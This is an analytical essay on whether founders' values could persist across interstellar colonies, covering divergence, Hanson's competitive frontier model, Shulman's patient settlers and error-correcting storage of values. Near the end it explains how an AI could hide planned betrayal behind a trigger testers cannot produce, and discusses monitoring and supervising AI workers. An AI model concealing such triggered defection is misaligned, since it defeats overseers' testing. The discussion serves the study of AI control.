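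The planetary scientist Ian Crawford hopes that colonies' values will diverge. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (Crawford, 2015) starts from Francis Fukuyama's suggestion that the world is slowly converging on one political and cultural system. This would bring peace but end the rivalry that drives art and philosophy. Crawford argues that interstellar colonies would reopen history by allowing what John Stuart Mill called "different experiments of living". He also quotes the novelist Olaf Stapledon, who imagined a commonwealth of very different worlds that pooled their experience to reach new levels of thought.

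Stapledon was writing about the planets of the solar system, which could easily stay in contact and pool their experience. Across the galaxy, each world would receive news of the others' experiments tens of thousands of years late. That might suit Crawford's purpose, since old discoveries can still be useful and a long delay would stop any one culture from dominating the rest. Crawford is less sure about politics. He expects attempts at political unity between stars to look hopeless, but asks whether they necessarily are, and whether colonies founded as liberal democracies would remain so or become dictatorships. He also asks whether anyone ought to try to prevent that, or whether each colony's independence should be sacrosanct.

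### What happened when people lost quick contact

Both sides assume that isolated colonies would change. Wright and colleagues say that slow communication led Europe's overseas colonies to develop distinct cultures, and that the home countries kept control of some of them only by sending troops at great expense. History supports part of this, but the results varied with what people were trying to preserve.

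Spain's American empire shows that an empire can lose control of daily government long before its colonies give up its religion. Spain governed most of that empire from across an ocean for about three hundred years. An official in Mexico City might wait most of a year for the king's answer to a question, and one in Manila, whose letters travelled by way of Mexico, two years or more. To allow for the delay, royal law let an official who received an order that made no sense locally reply "I obey but do not comply", suspend the order and write home to explain. When most of the colonies broke away in the early nineteenth century, the new republics generally kept Catholicism as their official faith, and they governed in Spanish. But contact had never stopped, because ships kept bringing bishops, friars and books. Catholic doctrine also changed so slowly that a year's delay hardly mattered, whereas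 a year was far too long to wait for decisions about taxes or labour.

Values changed much more in the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. People with the same Polynesian ancestry as the Māori settled there around 1500 and then lost touch with the mainland. The islands were too cold for the crops Polynesians grew elsewhere, so the settlers, the Moriori, lived by fishing, sealing and gathering, and numbered only about two thousand. Their language became distinct from Māori. According to their tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku ended a period of feuding by forbidding people to kill one another, and the Moriori kept his law for centuries while warfare remained common in New Zealand. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived on a European ship. The Moriori met in council, resolved to keep Nunuku's law and offered to share the islands. The newcomers killed some 300 of them and enslaved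 the others.

In little more than three centuries, two peoples with a common origin had come to hold opposite rules about killing, as the divergence argument predicts. But this history also counts against the premise that nobody can undo diversity, since renewed contact nearly destroyed the Moriori and their law.

The homeland can change more than the colony. Norse settlers reached Iceland in the late ninth century, and Icelanders today can still read their medieval sagas without great difficulty, while Norwegian has changed much more since medieval times. A ruler who wanted distant colonies to match Earth would have to prevent change on Earth as well as in the colonies.

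Long delay did not prevent agreement in ancient Jewish religious law. A court in Jerusalem began each month when it accepted witnesses' reports of the new moon, and couriers carried the news to other communities. A lunar month has 29 or 30 days, so communities that the couriers could not reach in time did not know which of two days was the right one for a festival, and kept both. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, a Space Review essay on how to govern under signal delay, states that "No doctrine will conquer delay" but includes these couriers among its examples.

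During the first millennium, Jewish authorities gradually replaced observation with calculation. Anyone who knew the rules could then work out the calendar alone, so communities thousands of kilometres apart could begin Passover on the same day without communicating. This worked only if they used exactly the same rules. In 922, Jews in Palestine and Babylonia kept Passover two days apart because their authorities disagreed by about 36 minutes over one threshold in the calculation. After an angry exchange of letters, the Babylonian version prevailed, and Jewish communities worldwide still use it. The old delay in receiving news of the date left one permanent difference. Orthodox communities outside Israel still keep the second festival day, although the date has been certain for many centuries.

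### Agreement without contact

The calendar is a small example of the main objection to the divergence view, which is that agents that start out identical and do not change can agree even when distance prevents them from coordinating. Two copies of one calculator on opposite sides of the galaxy will give the same answer to the same sum. Likewise, if two colonies begin with the same values and nothing alters them, their values will still match after a million years without contact.

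This shows that the argument's opening premise is false as it stands. Communities need contact to keep the same values only if something is changing those values in different ways in different places. The premise sounds obvious because this has been true of every human society so far. The objection is compatible with Wright and colleagues' definition of a supercivilization, whose members keep some shared features from their common origin. Among agents that never changed, those features could include the founders' values.

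The light-lifetime limit fails for a similar reason, since it grows with lifespan. A ruler who lived for a million years would have a light-lifetime ten times the width of the Milky Way. The ruler still could not respond quickly to a distant rebellion, but would have little need to if the colonists did not want to rebel.

A defender of the divergence view can reply that nothing stays exactly the same for a million years, and that light lag keeps outsiders from correcting any small change in a colony's values. The disagreement is then about what causes values to change and whether those causes would still operate in populations very different from past ones.

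Death and imperfect teaching have probably been the largest cause of change in human values. Each generation has to learn its values from parents and friends who pass them on incompletely, and a message sent across the Milky Way would take about 4,000 generations to arrive. If people lived for 10,000 years, the same message would take only ten lifetimes. That would remove much of the change that comes from teaching the young, though nobody knows how much a person's values would shift over 10,000 years. Digital minds might remove this cause entirely, if their makers can copy values exactly and keep the copies intact.

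Biological evolution would also stop causing divergence. Torres's conditions for natural selection include inherited traits that vary across a population, so selection could not act on identical copies until some difference appeared. Ćirković describes a society of uploaded minds (human minds running on computers) with no genetic inheritance, no competition between kin groups and hardly any threat from its surroundings.

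But the same technology also gives values a new way to change, because a mind that runs on a computer can rewrite itself. Ćirković notes that most writers expect beings who are free to redesign themselves to become more diverse than any biological species. A digital population free to do so could therefore diverge much faster than the Moriori and the Māori did. It would stay uniform only if its members did not want to change their values or if something prevented them.

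The choice of settlers could also either increase or reduce divergence. Wright and colleagues point out that small and unusual groups founded many of Europe's colonies, for social and political reasons of their own. A colony of religious dissenters, for example, differs from its home country before it sets out. A single authority that controlled every launch could prevent this by sending only settlers who shared its values, which is the power Karnofsky has in mind. If many groups launched their own ships, the colonies would begin with different values, and faithful copying of those values would preserve the differences.

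Local conditions would continue to vary. One colony might live on the bright light of a large star and another on the dim light of a red dwarf, and they would need different laws about energy. But different laws do not always reflect different values. An agent whose only goal was to create as many happy creatures as possible might build in one system, mine in another and leave a third alone. Local conditions would change the colonists' ultimate values only if those values responded to experience, as human values seem to. The Moriori, for example, lived on a few cold islands with two thousand inhabitants, which may have made a ban on killing seem more necessary to them than to their relatives in New Zealand.

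Different information is harder to dismiss as a cause of divergence, because even agents who never intend to change their goals have to interpret them. Suppose every colony obeys a constitution that protects all persons, and each has an identical copy of the same judge. One judge has to decide whether an alien animal is a person, and another, 50,000 light-years away, has to decide whether a new kind of computer program is. Each ruling becomes a precedent for the next, and after enough cases the two colonies might protect different kinds of beings, although both judges have been faithful to the text. The quarrel of 922 was a mild case of this, since both sides wanted to keep Passover on the correct day but disagreed about which day that was.

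Within the galaxy, news of each ruling would eventually reach the other judge. If the judges would reach the same conclusions from the same evidence, whatever order it came in, they would agree again on every old question as the messages arrived, and would disagree only about recent ones. If early cases permanently shaped how they saw later ones, they might never agree again. Judges in galaxies that had passed out of contact could not compare rulings at all. A founder could reduce the risk of divergence by choosing simple goals, or by settling as many hard cases as possible before the ships left. The risk would be much greater for a value system that required its followers to keep reflecting on what is right.

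Minds that began as copies would also tend to change in the same ways. If the original judge had a hidden flaw that led it to abandon the constitution after a thousand years, every copy might abandon it at about the same time. So even if the founders could not keep their values from changing, the colonies might still end up with the same values.

The divergence argument is therefore strong for colonies of mortal people who raise and teach their children much as people do now, at least where delays run to thousands of years. If such people settle a galaxy, the founders' values are unlikely to hold across it. The argument is much weaker for settlers designed to have values that resist change, where it depends mainly on differences of interpretation and on rare failures. If the civilization settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, it would have about a hundred million colonies there,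 and even a one-in-a-million chance of a lasting change in each would give about a hundred of them new values. The founders could ignore those colonies unless the new values made them expand faster than everyone else.

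## The view that competition among settlers decides which values spread

The competition view predicts that colonies at the outer edge of settlement grow more alike, whereas the divergence view predicts that isolated colonies grow less alike. If a thousand groups set out with different creeds, a few of those creeds might make people slightly quicker to build and launch the next ships. The groups that hold them would reach the next stars first and leave most of the descendants there. After enough rounds, everyone at the edge would hold a creed that favours fast expansion, even if Earth's rulers forbade it.

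This process, called selection, could spread a single kind of value throughout space, much as universal lock-in would, but nobody would have chosen that value.

### Staying or launching

Hanson (1998) turned this idea into an economic model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Settlers travel in "seeds", land at "oases" such as stars, build up an industry there and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star against rivals arriving at a large fraction of light speed. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has the same designs.

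At each stop the settlers choose how long to stay. A longer stay gives them more to launch with but costs them time. They also choose how far, how fast and how well protected the seeds will be. The number of seeds from one oasis that survive the next trip is, on average,

G = R(s) / (C × A),

where R(s) is what the colony can spend on seeds after staying for a time s, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to arrive. If the seeds fly a distance x at speed v, the settlers advance at an average speed of

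x / (s + x/v).

The settlers at the front are the ones who make this speed as high as possible while keeping G at 1 or more, so that they do not die out.

For example, suppose a colony builds for 100 years and then launches a thousand seeds at half the speed of light towards stars 50 light-years away, and one seed survives. Each step takes 200 years, so the front moves at a quarter of the speed of light. A second group does the same but spends an extra ten years at every stop building temples. After a thousand stops it is 10,000 years behind, and every good star on its route is already occupied.

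Hanson shows that at a stable front, an average of exactly one seed from each oasis survives. If two survived, the settlers could pull ahead by launching a little sooner or flying a little farther and accepting the extra losses, which means they were not yet at the front. By the same reasoning, protecting seeds is extremely valuable. If an ordinary seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting through, a seed that suffers half the losses per light-year has a one-in-a-million chance, so settlers would devote up to a million times as many resources to it.

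If seeds face a constant risk per light-year, nobody at the front launches until growth at home has begun to slow. Hanson infers that people who wanted their descendants to win the race would stay in the solar system until its economy had stopped speeding up, so the winners would not be the first to leave.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson retold the model ten years later as a description of life a million years from now. Frontier colonists spend almost nothing on luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left it. Their lives are about as hard as those of wild animals or most people in history, though Hanson thinks they could still find nobility and happiness in them. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that the model's assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

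### What happens behind the front

In the 1998 model, delays and accidents put most settlers behind the front, and each generation falls a little farther back on average. Later generations find more stars occupied, settle for poorer ones, stay longer at each and send out more seeds. But they have inherited the wish to be at the front, so they leave again as soon as they can. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. After the wave passed, a region would be nearly empty, with its best resources gone and the rest untouched. Slower settlers might later live off what remained. If they moved at less than about 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they would reach less than half its volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49.

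In the later account, by contrast, the people left behind at an oasis decide what the region is like for a long time afterwards. Leaving a few people there barely sets back a frontier colony, so the race selects only weakly against it. Those people can develop the oasis and resettle the deserted ones nearby, and Hanson assumes that they can repel any later arrival. What they want is "somewhat arbitrary", in Hanson's words, because the race did not select for it.

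This considerably weakens the competition view as an explanation of which values prevail. Almost all the settled volume eventually lies far behind the front. In the 1998 version, competition also decides what happens there, because it leaves the region empty. In the later version, competition determines which settlers pass through, but the values that last are whatever else those settlers happened to care about, provided they cared enough to leave someone behind.

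Wei Dai had raised a related objection on a mailing list in 1998, suggesting that rival regions might need to hurry only at their borders, so the interior of each could stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to see.

### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

If competition selects only weakly against settlers who hold a little back from expansion, they might be able to keep all their values and still win. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces this idea to Carl Shulman, later a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*. In 2012 Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman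 argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. If the Locusts were instead bound to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians' values would hardly matter.

According to this argument, any probe that is to cross space and build an industry at the other end needs an AI to run it, detailed maps of the sky and a vast library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes). Instructions about what to do after the expansion might add a billionth to that. Since the data would be a small part of a craft that is mostly fuel, shielding and machinery, the instructions might slow the craft by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Shulman expected random events such as meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars to matter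 far more. The instructions could even be a single line telling the probes to obey orders sent after them.

The Eudaimonians also have to be patient. They expand at nearly top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start making happy people. Until then they behave much like Locusts, and will even take apart a solar system for fuel if they gain more than they lose by it. Burning resources for speed gains less and less as the empty places run out, so the Eudaimonians stop well before the end, unlike the Locusts, who have no reason to.

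Shulman conceded that in an endless universe even the smallest speed penalty would matter, because the faster side would eventually surround the slower one and take almost everything beyond it. But the affectable universe is only about 16.5 billion light-years in radius, which is too small for a tiny difference in speed to grow into a large lead.

Hanson largely agreed in the comments that a group controlling a large part of the frontier at the start could control a large part of the resources left at the end. The group would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and turn to its own aims only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect it. Hanson added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

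Other readers were less convinced. One asked whether the Locusts would win by turning every new star into a probe factory while the Eudaimonians stopped to make people happy. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would build probe factories too, until there was nowhere left to send probes. Another doubted that anyone would pay to launch probes whose purpose was other people's happiness. Shulman thought Locusts would find it harder to win support, since the first launches would need a huge effort and pure expansion is not an exciting cause. The same reader pointed out that a mutation might produce probes whose only goal was expansion, and that patience is an advantage only if the owners of a star can defend it with few resources. If they cannot, they must keep putting all their resources into weapons after the race for empty stars is over. Shulman replied that distances between stars are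 large, but conceded that the needs of defence could interfere with very long-term plans.

### How large a speed penalty matters

To estimate how wrong Shulman's guess of a trillionth could be, suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart at the same moment, each expands at a constant speed, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. At equal speeds, each side gets half of the stars. If one is slower, the border curves around the slower side. The table gives the slower side's share of everything within 10 billion light-years.

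| Speed penalty | Distance lost over 10 billion light-years | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.96% |
| One in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 46% |
| One in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% |
| One in 100 million | 100 light-years | 0.01% |
| One third (0.2 against 0.3 of light speed) | 3.3 billion light-years | A ball 12 light-years in radius |

The penalty starts to matter when the distance lost over the whole journey approaches the distance between the two homes. Here that happens at about one in a billion, so Shulman's estimate could be too low by a factor of a hundred without much harm, but not by a factor of a thousand. Settlers at 0.2 of light speed against rivals at 0.3 would be left with a few dozen stars. (At those speeds neither side could actually travel 10 billion light-years. The expansion of space would limit the faster one to about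 5 billion.)

When two groups both start from Earth, no distance between their homes protects the slower one. Near light speed, a group that is slower by one part in a trillion would arrive about four days late after 10 billion light-years, so launching a week earlier would more than make up for it. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives the general rule that waiting for a faster ship is worthwhile if the delay is shorter than the travel time saved. Over a billion light-years, a group travelling at nearly the speed of light should wait up to a year to gain a billionth in speed.

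So the Eudaimonians must be at least as fast as the Locusts. This is difficult because, near the speed of light, even a small increase in speed takes much more energy. Sandberg finds that if a civilization turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. It can turn 14 per cent of the mass into probes if they are to reach 99 per cent of light speed, but only 4.5 per cent if they are to reach 99.9 per cent. Settlers travelling at 99.9 per cent of light speed, with Locusts 10 light-years away travelling at 99.99 per cent, would end up with a ball about 5,500 light-years in radius, much smaller than the Milky Way.

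Physical limits may save competing settlers from having to burn more and more resources to go faster. Gas hits a fast-moving probe like radiation and dust hits it like explosives, and at some speed no shielding is enough. Once both sides reach the highest speed their probes can survive, neither can outrun the other, and extra probes help only if a rival's probe fails on the way. Sandberg also finds that reaching top speed would use very little compared with the resources a civilization could reach, and concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste much. The exception is a race in which the settlers lost touch with one another before agreeing on ground rules.

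When groups start at the same time, the richer one normally wins, because it can copy every move the poorer one makes and go somewhat faster. But it can still lose by being impatient. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years for the direct trip, but it first settles nearby stars, uses their resources for a faster launch and arrives after 214 years in total.

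A group's values could slow it far more by making it cautious than by making its instructions heavier. Suppose the Eudaimonians travel as fast as the Locusts, at nearly the speed of light, but take five years longer to decide whether to colonize space. Their share falls from a half to a quarter. If they take more than ten years longer, the Locusts reach the Eudaimonians' home before any Eudaimonians have left.

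*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum essay on which values are likely to dominate space, accepts that Shulman's argument shrinks the differences between many value systems but calls it "far from unassailable". In the discussion below the essay, its author imagines settlers who want to expand only if they can do so safely. They could form their own group and lose the race to less careful rivals, or join those rivals and be pushed out for slowing them down. A reader added that some values might forbid a necessary step. If the most advanced technology could be built only by creating minds that suffer, a civilization that refused to create them would be at the mercy of those that were willing to. Shulman's argument does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the Eudaimonians are willing to do everything the Locusts do until the race is over.

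### When competition replaces choice

Assadi asks more generally when the world would have an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes it in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although the early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they replaced. In space, actors who wanted resources for anything except copying themselves might lose out in the same way.

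Most people today live under much weaker pressure. Assadi gives two reasons why this might not last. First, if fixed resources can produce only so much, wealth per person cannot grow forever, and population might then grow until people had little to spare beyond what they needed to survive. Second, technology has been changing too fast for competition to settle on the best way of using it. If it stopped changing, the most competitive practices would have time to spread everywhere.

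Three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Without one, competitors might coordinate. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots, moving along one spot each day and policing the system themselves. Or defence might be so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

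For someone who thinks that competition must win if all three are missing, Assadi gives a lower limit on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 per cent would have to accept at least a 12 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi does not defend any particular figure, and argues only that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence that at least one of the conditions fails.

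Space makes the first two conditions harder to meet. A world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time in which settlers could still spread. An agreement not to burn resources would suit both Eudaimonians and, for example, a sect that wanted to fill galaxies with temples, since waste would leave each with less. Locusts would have no reason to sign, because racing to settle space is all they want. The others would have to stop them from launching, which would require something close to a government.

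Hanson thinks that the crucial time for this begins when competing groups can first travel between the stars. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, later and better-equipped ships can overrun anyone who leaves without permission, but this becomes steadily harder as growth slows. Once enough different settlers are far enough away and moving fast enough, the centre can no longer influence them with threats or rewards. If a strong government had by then made sure that every colonist had nearly the same personality, and that each would keep its neighbours and descendants from changing, colonists with that personality could control the whole expansion and keep it slow if they wanted to.

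Shulman's patient settlers don't need a government or a treaty, but they still depend on the third condition. They can stop racing and pursue their own values only if nobody can take their stars afterwards.

### Selection needs variation

Hanson says the selection argument requires personalities that stay stable from one generation to the next, many generations, and enough variety among the settlers. The first and last requirements can conflict. A fast colony's descendants have to inherit whatever made it fast, but if they inherit everything perfectly, no faster colony ever appears. Hanson acknowledged in the 1998 mailing-list discussion that it was unclear how much such settlers would mutate.

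Shulman expected very little mutation, because computers can compare several copies of their data and correct errors. Without mutation, selection could only act on differences among the groups that originally left. The front would end up only as expansionist as the most expansionist group that launched. If a single group launched, or if every group began with the same values, there would be no differences to select among. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* similarly concludes that if a civilization locks in its values before competition has had time to change them, selection can only act between civilizations. This would probably be much weaker than selection within a civilization that has not locked in its values.

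The number of generations depends on how far a probe can fly without stopping. Travelling 5 billion light-years would take 100 million generations in hops of 50 light-years, but about 80 in hops of 60 million light-years, the longest that Olson used to model intergalactic settlement. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross even a million light-years in one trip. Sandberg starts from an earlier design in which a civilization uses a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, where they build more probes for the stars there. That would leave so few generations between galaxies that competition would have little opportunity to change the settlers. The disagreement remains open because nobody has built either kind of craft.

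Most copying errors would break the probe or change something that has no effect on its speed, and these would not spread far. An error that made a colony faster would be much more damaging, because the colony's descendants would get slightly ahead of their neighbours and could then move sideways into the neighbours' path. Suppose the settled region is a growing sphere and one colony on its surface becomes 1 per cent faster than the rest. If this happens when the sphere's radius is 1 billion light-years, simple geometry implies that the colony's descendants will occupy only about 1.3 per cent of the front by the time the radius reaches 5 billion. If it happens when the radius is 10 light-years, they will occupy about 98 per cent by then.

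Founders who wanted their values to survive would therefore need the most reliable copying, and the closest monitoring of one another's launches, in the first few steps away from home. A runaway colony is also easiest to stop at that stage. Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch settlers who get ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

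## The view that probes can carry fixed values anywhere

If founders could copy their values perfectly, isolation would not make their colonies diverge, and there would be no altered values for competition to select. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that they could come close. They would store their values as complete minds, correct errors in the stored data, and keep checking the working AI systems against the originals. Every expedition would carry the same values and safeguards, and a procedure for settling differences if two expeditions later met.

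Most of the argument concerns a single institution on Earth, and the extension to space takes only a few sentences. If one such institution can keep its values for a billion years, a million copies of it can do the same without any contact between them.

### Storing values as minds

Unlike a written creed, a stored mind could answer questions that the founders of a colony never imagined. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. The stored mind might be an emulation of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one, or an AI that had spent years discussing borderline cases with the founders. Whenever the colony faced an unclear case, it would start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the case and follow the ruling. Because each copy would be new, its values would have had no time to change.

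Copies of an emulated founder might each look after their own interests. If a king put copies of his mind in charge of a thousand probes, each copy could want to rule the others. Finnveden and colleagues expect purpose-built AI to serve better if its makers can solve the alignment problem, which they think is easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a race. Human-level systems would be enough, and without competitors the institution could spend years studying each one. It could also tolerate small mismatches, since an AI meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction would do its job even if it judged a few borderline cases differently from its makers. Founders racing rivals to colonize space would have much less time to study their systems.

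Stored minds would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. Olson cites estimates that a human brain holds hundreds of terabytes of information and that DNA can already store hundreds of petabytes per gram, so one gram could hold roughly a thousand minds. This supports Shulman's claim that instructions about values would hardly slow a probe.

### Correcting errors in the copies

Cosmic rays and worn parts occasionally flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest defence is to keep several copies of each bit, compare them at regular intervals and reset them all to whatever the majority shows. Suppose each copy has a probability p of flipping in one period, independently of the others. With an odd number n of copies, the majority will be wrong with probability

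P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. If p is 0.01 and there are five copies, at least three have to flip. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the probability that exactly three flip is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098. Four or five flips are so rare that they barely change the total. The majority therefore fails about once in 100,000 periods. With 11 copies, it fails about 4 times in 10 billion.

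The copies need regular repair. If nobody reset them, each would probably have flipped at least once within 69 periods, and the majority would soon no longer show what the original was.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. The table compares this case with one where, once in a million periods, a single event also corrupts every copy in the same way.

| Copies of each bit | How often the majority fails, with independent errors only | How often it fails, with the shared event added |
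|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in a million |
| 21 | 1 in 31 million billion | 1 in a million |

Going from 11 copies to 21 does not protect against a problem that affects every copy. A meteorite might hit the building that holds them all, a manufacturer might put the same faulty chip in every machine, or the error-correcting program might have a bug. Founders can reduce these risks by keeping copies far apart and on different kinds of hardware, and by replacing any that fail. Colonies around different stars are about as well protected from shared accidents as copies can be, but if they all have the same design, they share its flaws.

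A reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. If a computer keeps five copies of each bit and corrects them daily, the chance of even one error in the petabyte over the billion years is about 1 in 10,000. To guard against larger accidents, Finnveden assumed five such sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per day of losing its data and each restored within a day. The chance that at least one site always survives is then 99.96 per cent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a lot for all of a civilization's data but little for the minds of a few judges.

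The scheme assumes that a working civilization supplies power and replaces old hardware. No code can recover the data on a disk left in a vault until its material decays. A probe travelling between galaxies for millions or billions of years would have no industry around it, so it would have to carry its own spare parts and energy, or a storage material that lasts the whole trip.

A similar method can correct errors in computation as well as in storage. In a scheme that goes back to John von Neumann, engineers break a long calculation into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. The number of machines per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation a million times longer needs only modestly more machines per step.

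Light lag does little to hinder this. Each colony can correct its own copies, and colonies in the same galaxy can also check one another's by exchanging a short digital fingerprint of the stored file. If a colony's fingerprint did not match, it could request a replacement from its neighbours. The wait of a few years or decades would matter little, because the file is never supposed to change.

### When the data stays the same and its meaning changes

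Error correction keeps a computer's data intact and its programs running as written, but it does not prevent changes that come from running those programs correctly, such as learning. Any AI that manages a colony has to study the local planets, invent tools for them and adjust its habits. If its goals were stored in a separate file, it could do all this without changing them. Human values, however, seem to be spread through many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so learning about one thing can change what a person wants in other areas. Finnveden and colleagues say that if AGI turns out the same way, it is hard to be confident that experience would never alter its goals.

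Goals also refer to things in the world, and ideas about those things can change. Suppose the founders' law forbids killing, and the colonists later learn to pause a mind and restart it. One colony decides that pausing a troublesome citizen for a million years is a long prison sentence, and another that it is murder. Both still have an exact copy of the founders' text. A bigger discovery might leave a goal with nothing to refer to, as would happen if a state founded to protect souls concluded that souls don't exist. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal depends on a picture of the world that the agent has given up.

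Religious authorities have already handled a small case of changed circumstances. Muslims pray towards the Kaaba in Mecca, which is awkward on a spacecraft that circles the Earth every 90 minutes. Before Malaysia's first astronaut flew in 2007, a Malaysian religious council ruled that he should face the Kaaba if he could, otherwise its projection into space, then the Earth, and if none of these was possible, any direction. He could have called home about anything the council had missed, which a distant colony could not do.

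*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that people often group together as drift in AI agents. In commitment drift, the goal is no longer in the information the agent is working from. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but loses the link between it and the object it is about. Comparing files would easily reveal that a colony had deleted its ban on killing, but not that a colony was pausing its dissidents while still reciting the ban. There is also no agreed standard for telling drift from sensible adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

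A flaw in reasoning that all the colonies share could do even more damage. For example, an AI in a civilization whose only goal is to create as much happiness as possible might find an argument that a new kind of mind produces twice as much happiness from the same energy. If the argument contains a mistake that no AI of that design can see, every colony that hears it might fill its galaxy with minds that feel nothing, while believing that it is still pursuing the founders' goal. The founders could prevent this by fixing the exact design of the happy minds in advance, but any mistake in that design would then be permanent.

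### What a central interpreter does, and how light lag removes it

The central interpreter that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends would keep everyone coordinated, and it could also devote a lot of resources to getting each ruling right. The institution's officials would then only have to understand roughly how it would rule and want to obey it. This is easier to test than whether each official has fully grasped a complicated set of values, and a loyal official who meets an unfamiliar case will ask the interpreter.

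Asking home a question and waiting for the answer is impractical for colonies around distant stars and often impossible for colonies in other galaxies. By Olson's formula, if a civilization expands at 0.8 of light speed, new colonies in only about 6 per cent of its final volume could ever get an answer from home to even one question.

Each star system could still have its own interpreter, with ample resources and loyal officials. The founders would keep most of the benefits within each system but lose the single ruling that everyone follows. The argument for universal lock-in therefore depends on whether separate interpreters would keep reaching the same conclusions.

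### The remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to send a fresh copy of the original judge with every expedition, so that all the local interpreters start from the same mind and should give the same ruling on the same case. But unfamiliar cases would be hard to explain to the judge. A judge from ancient Babylon would need years of lessons before deciding who owned a computer program, and whoever planned the lessons could influence the verdict. Each lesson would also make the judge a little less like the original, which would bring back the risk of divergence that the copy was meant to remove.

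*AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting several copies, giving them the evidence in different orders and letting them decide what further copies should hear. If the verdict depends on an order that the judges consider irrelevant, something has gone wrong. This takes time and computing power, and if the judges can suffer, a civilization that repeatedly starts and resets them might be committing an atrocity. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be possible to design minds that the process would not harm, but unscrupulous founders might not bother.

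A vote among copies can remove random errors of judgment, much as it removes random bit flips. It could also keep colonies in agreement on close questions. Suppose a judge would rule one way 55 per cent of the time and the other way 45 per cent, because of chance variations in its reasoning. If every colony asked one judge, nearly half would disagree with the rest. If each colony instead took a majority vote of 1,001 copies whose chance variations were independent, fewer than one colony in a thousand would reach the less likely verdict, even without any contact between them.

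The extra computing would be feasible for important cases, but a vote cannot correct a bias that all the voters share. Local circumstances might also push every judge in one colony in the same direction. Simulations with language models show on a small scale that a population can misrepresent the values it was meant to reproduce even when its members' values are stable. In the simulated societies of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9 to 6.4 per cent of the characters, depending on the model, shifted their values under the stricter of two tests. Yet the population's spread of values was badly distorted compared with the survey of real people on which the simulation was based.

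Most AIs in a colony would be workers rather than judges, and would have to keep learning. An engineer might spend years on a new reactor while a less exposed copy checked each design for danger, and the institution could often reset workers to a tested state. Supervisors could also simulate temptations to disloyalty and try to read the workers' internal computations. But they cannot test everything. An AI could plan to betray its makers only when it saw the prime factors of a certain huge number, because it could easily check the factors but testers would find them practically impossible to produce. Testers on Earth could also only approximate what an AI would encounter a billion years later in another galaxy, so supervision would have to continue there.

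An institution that still feared drift could ban the thinking that leads to it. Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would study ethics. Simple systems would recognize troublesome arguments and keep them away from everyone else. If the institution could not resolve a dilemma safely, it would choose a poor but not disastrous option. At the extreme, it would stop all technological progress so that fewer new dilemmas arose.

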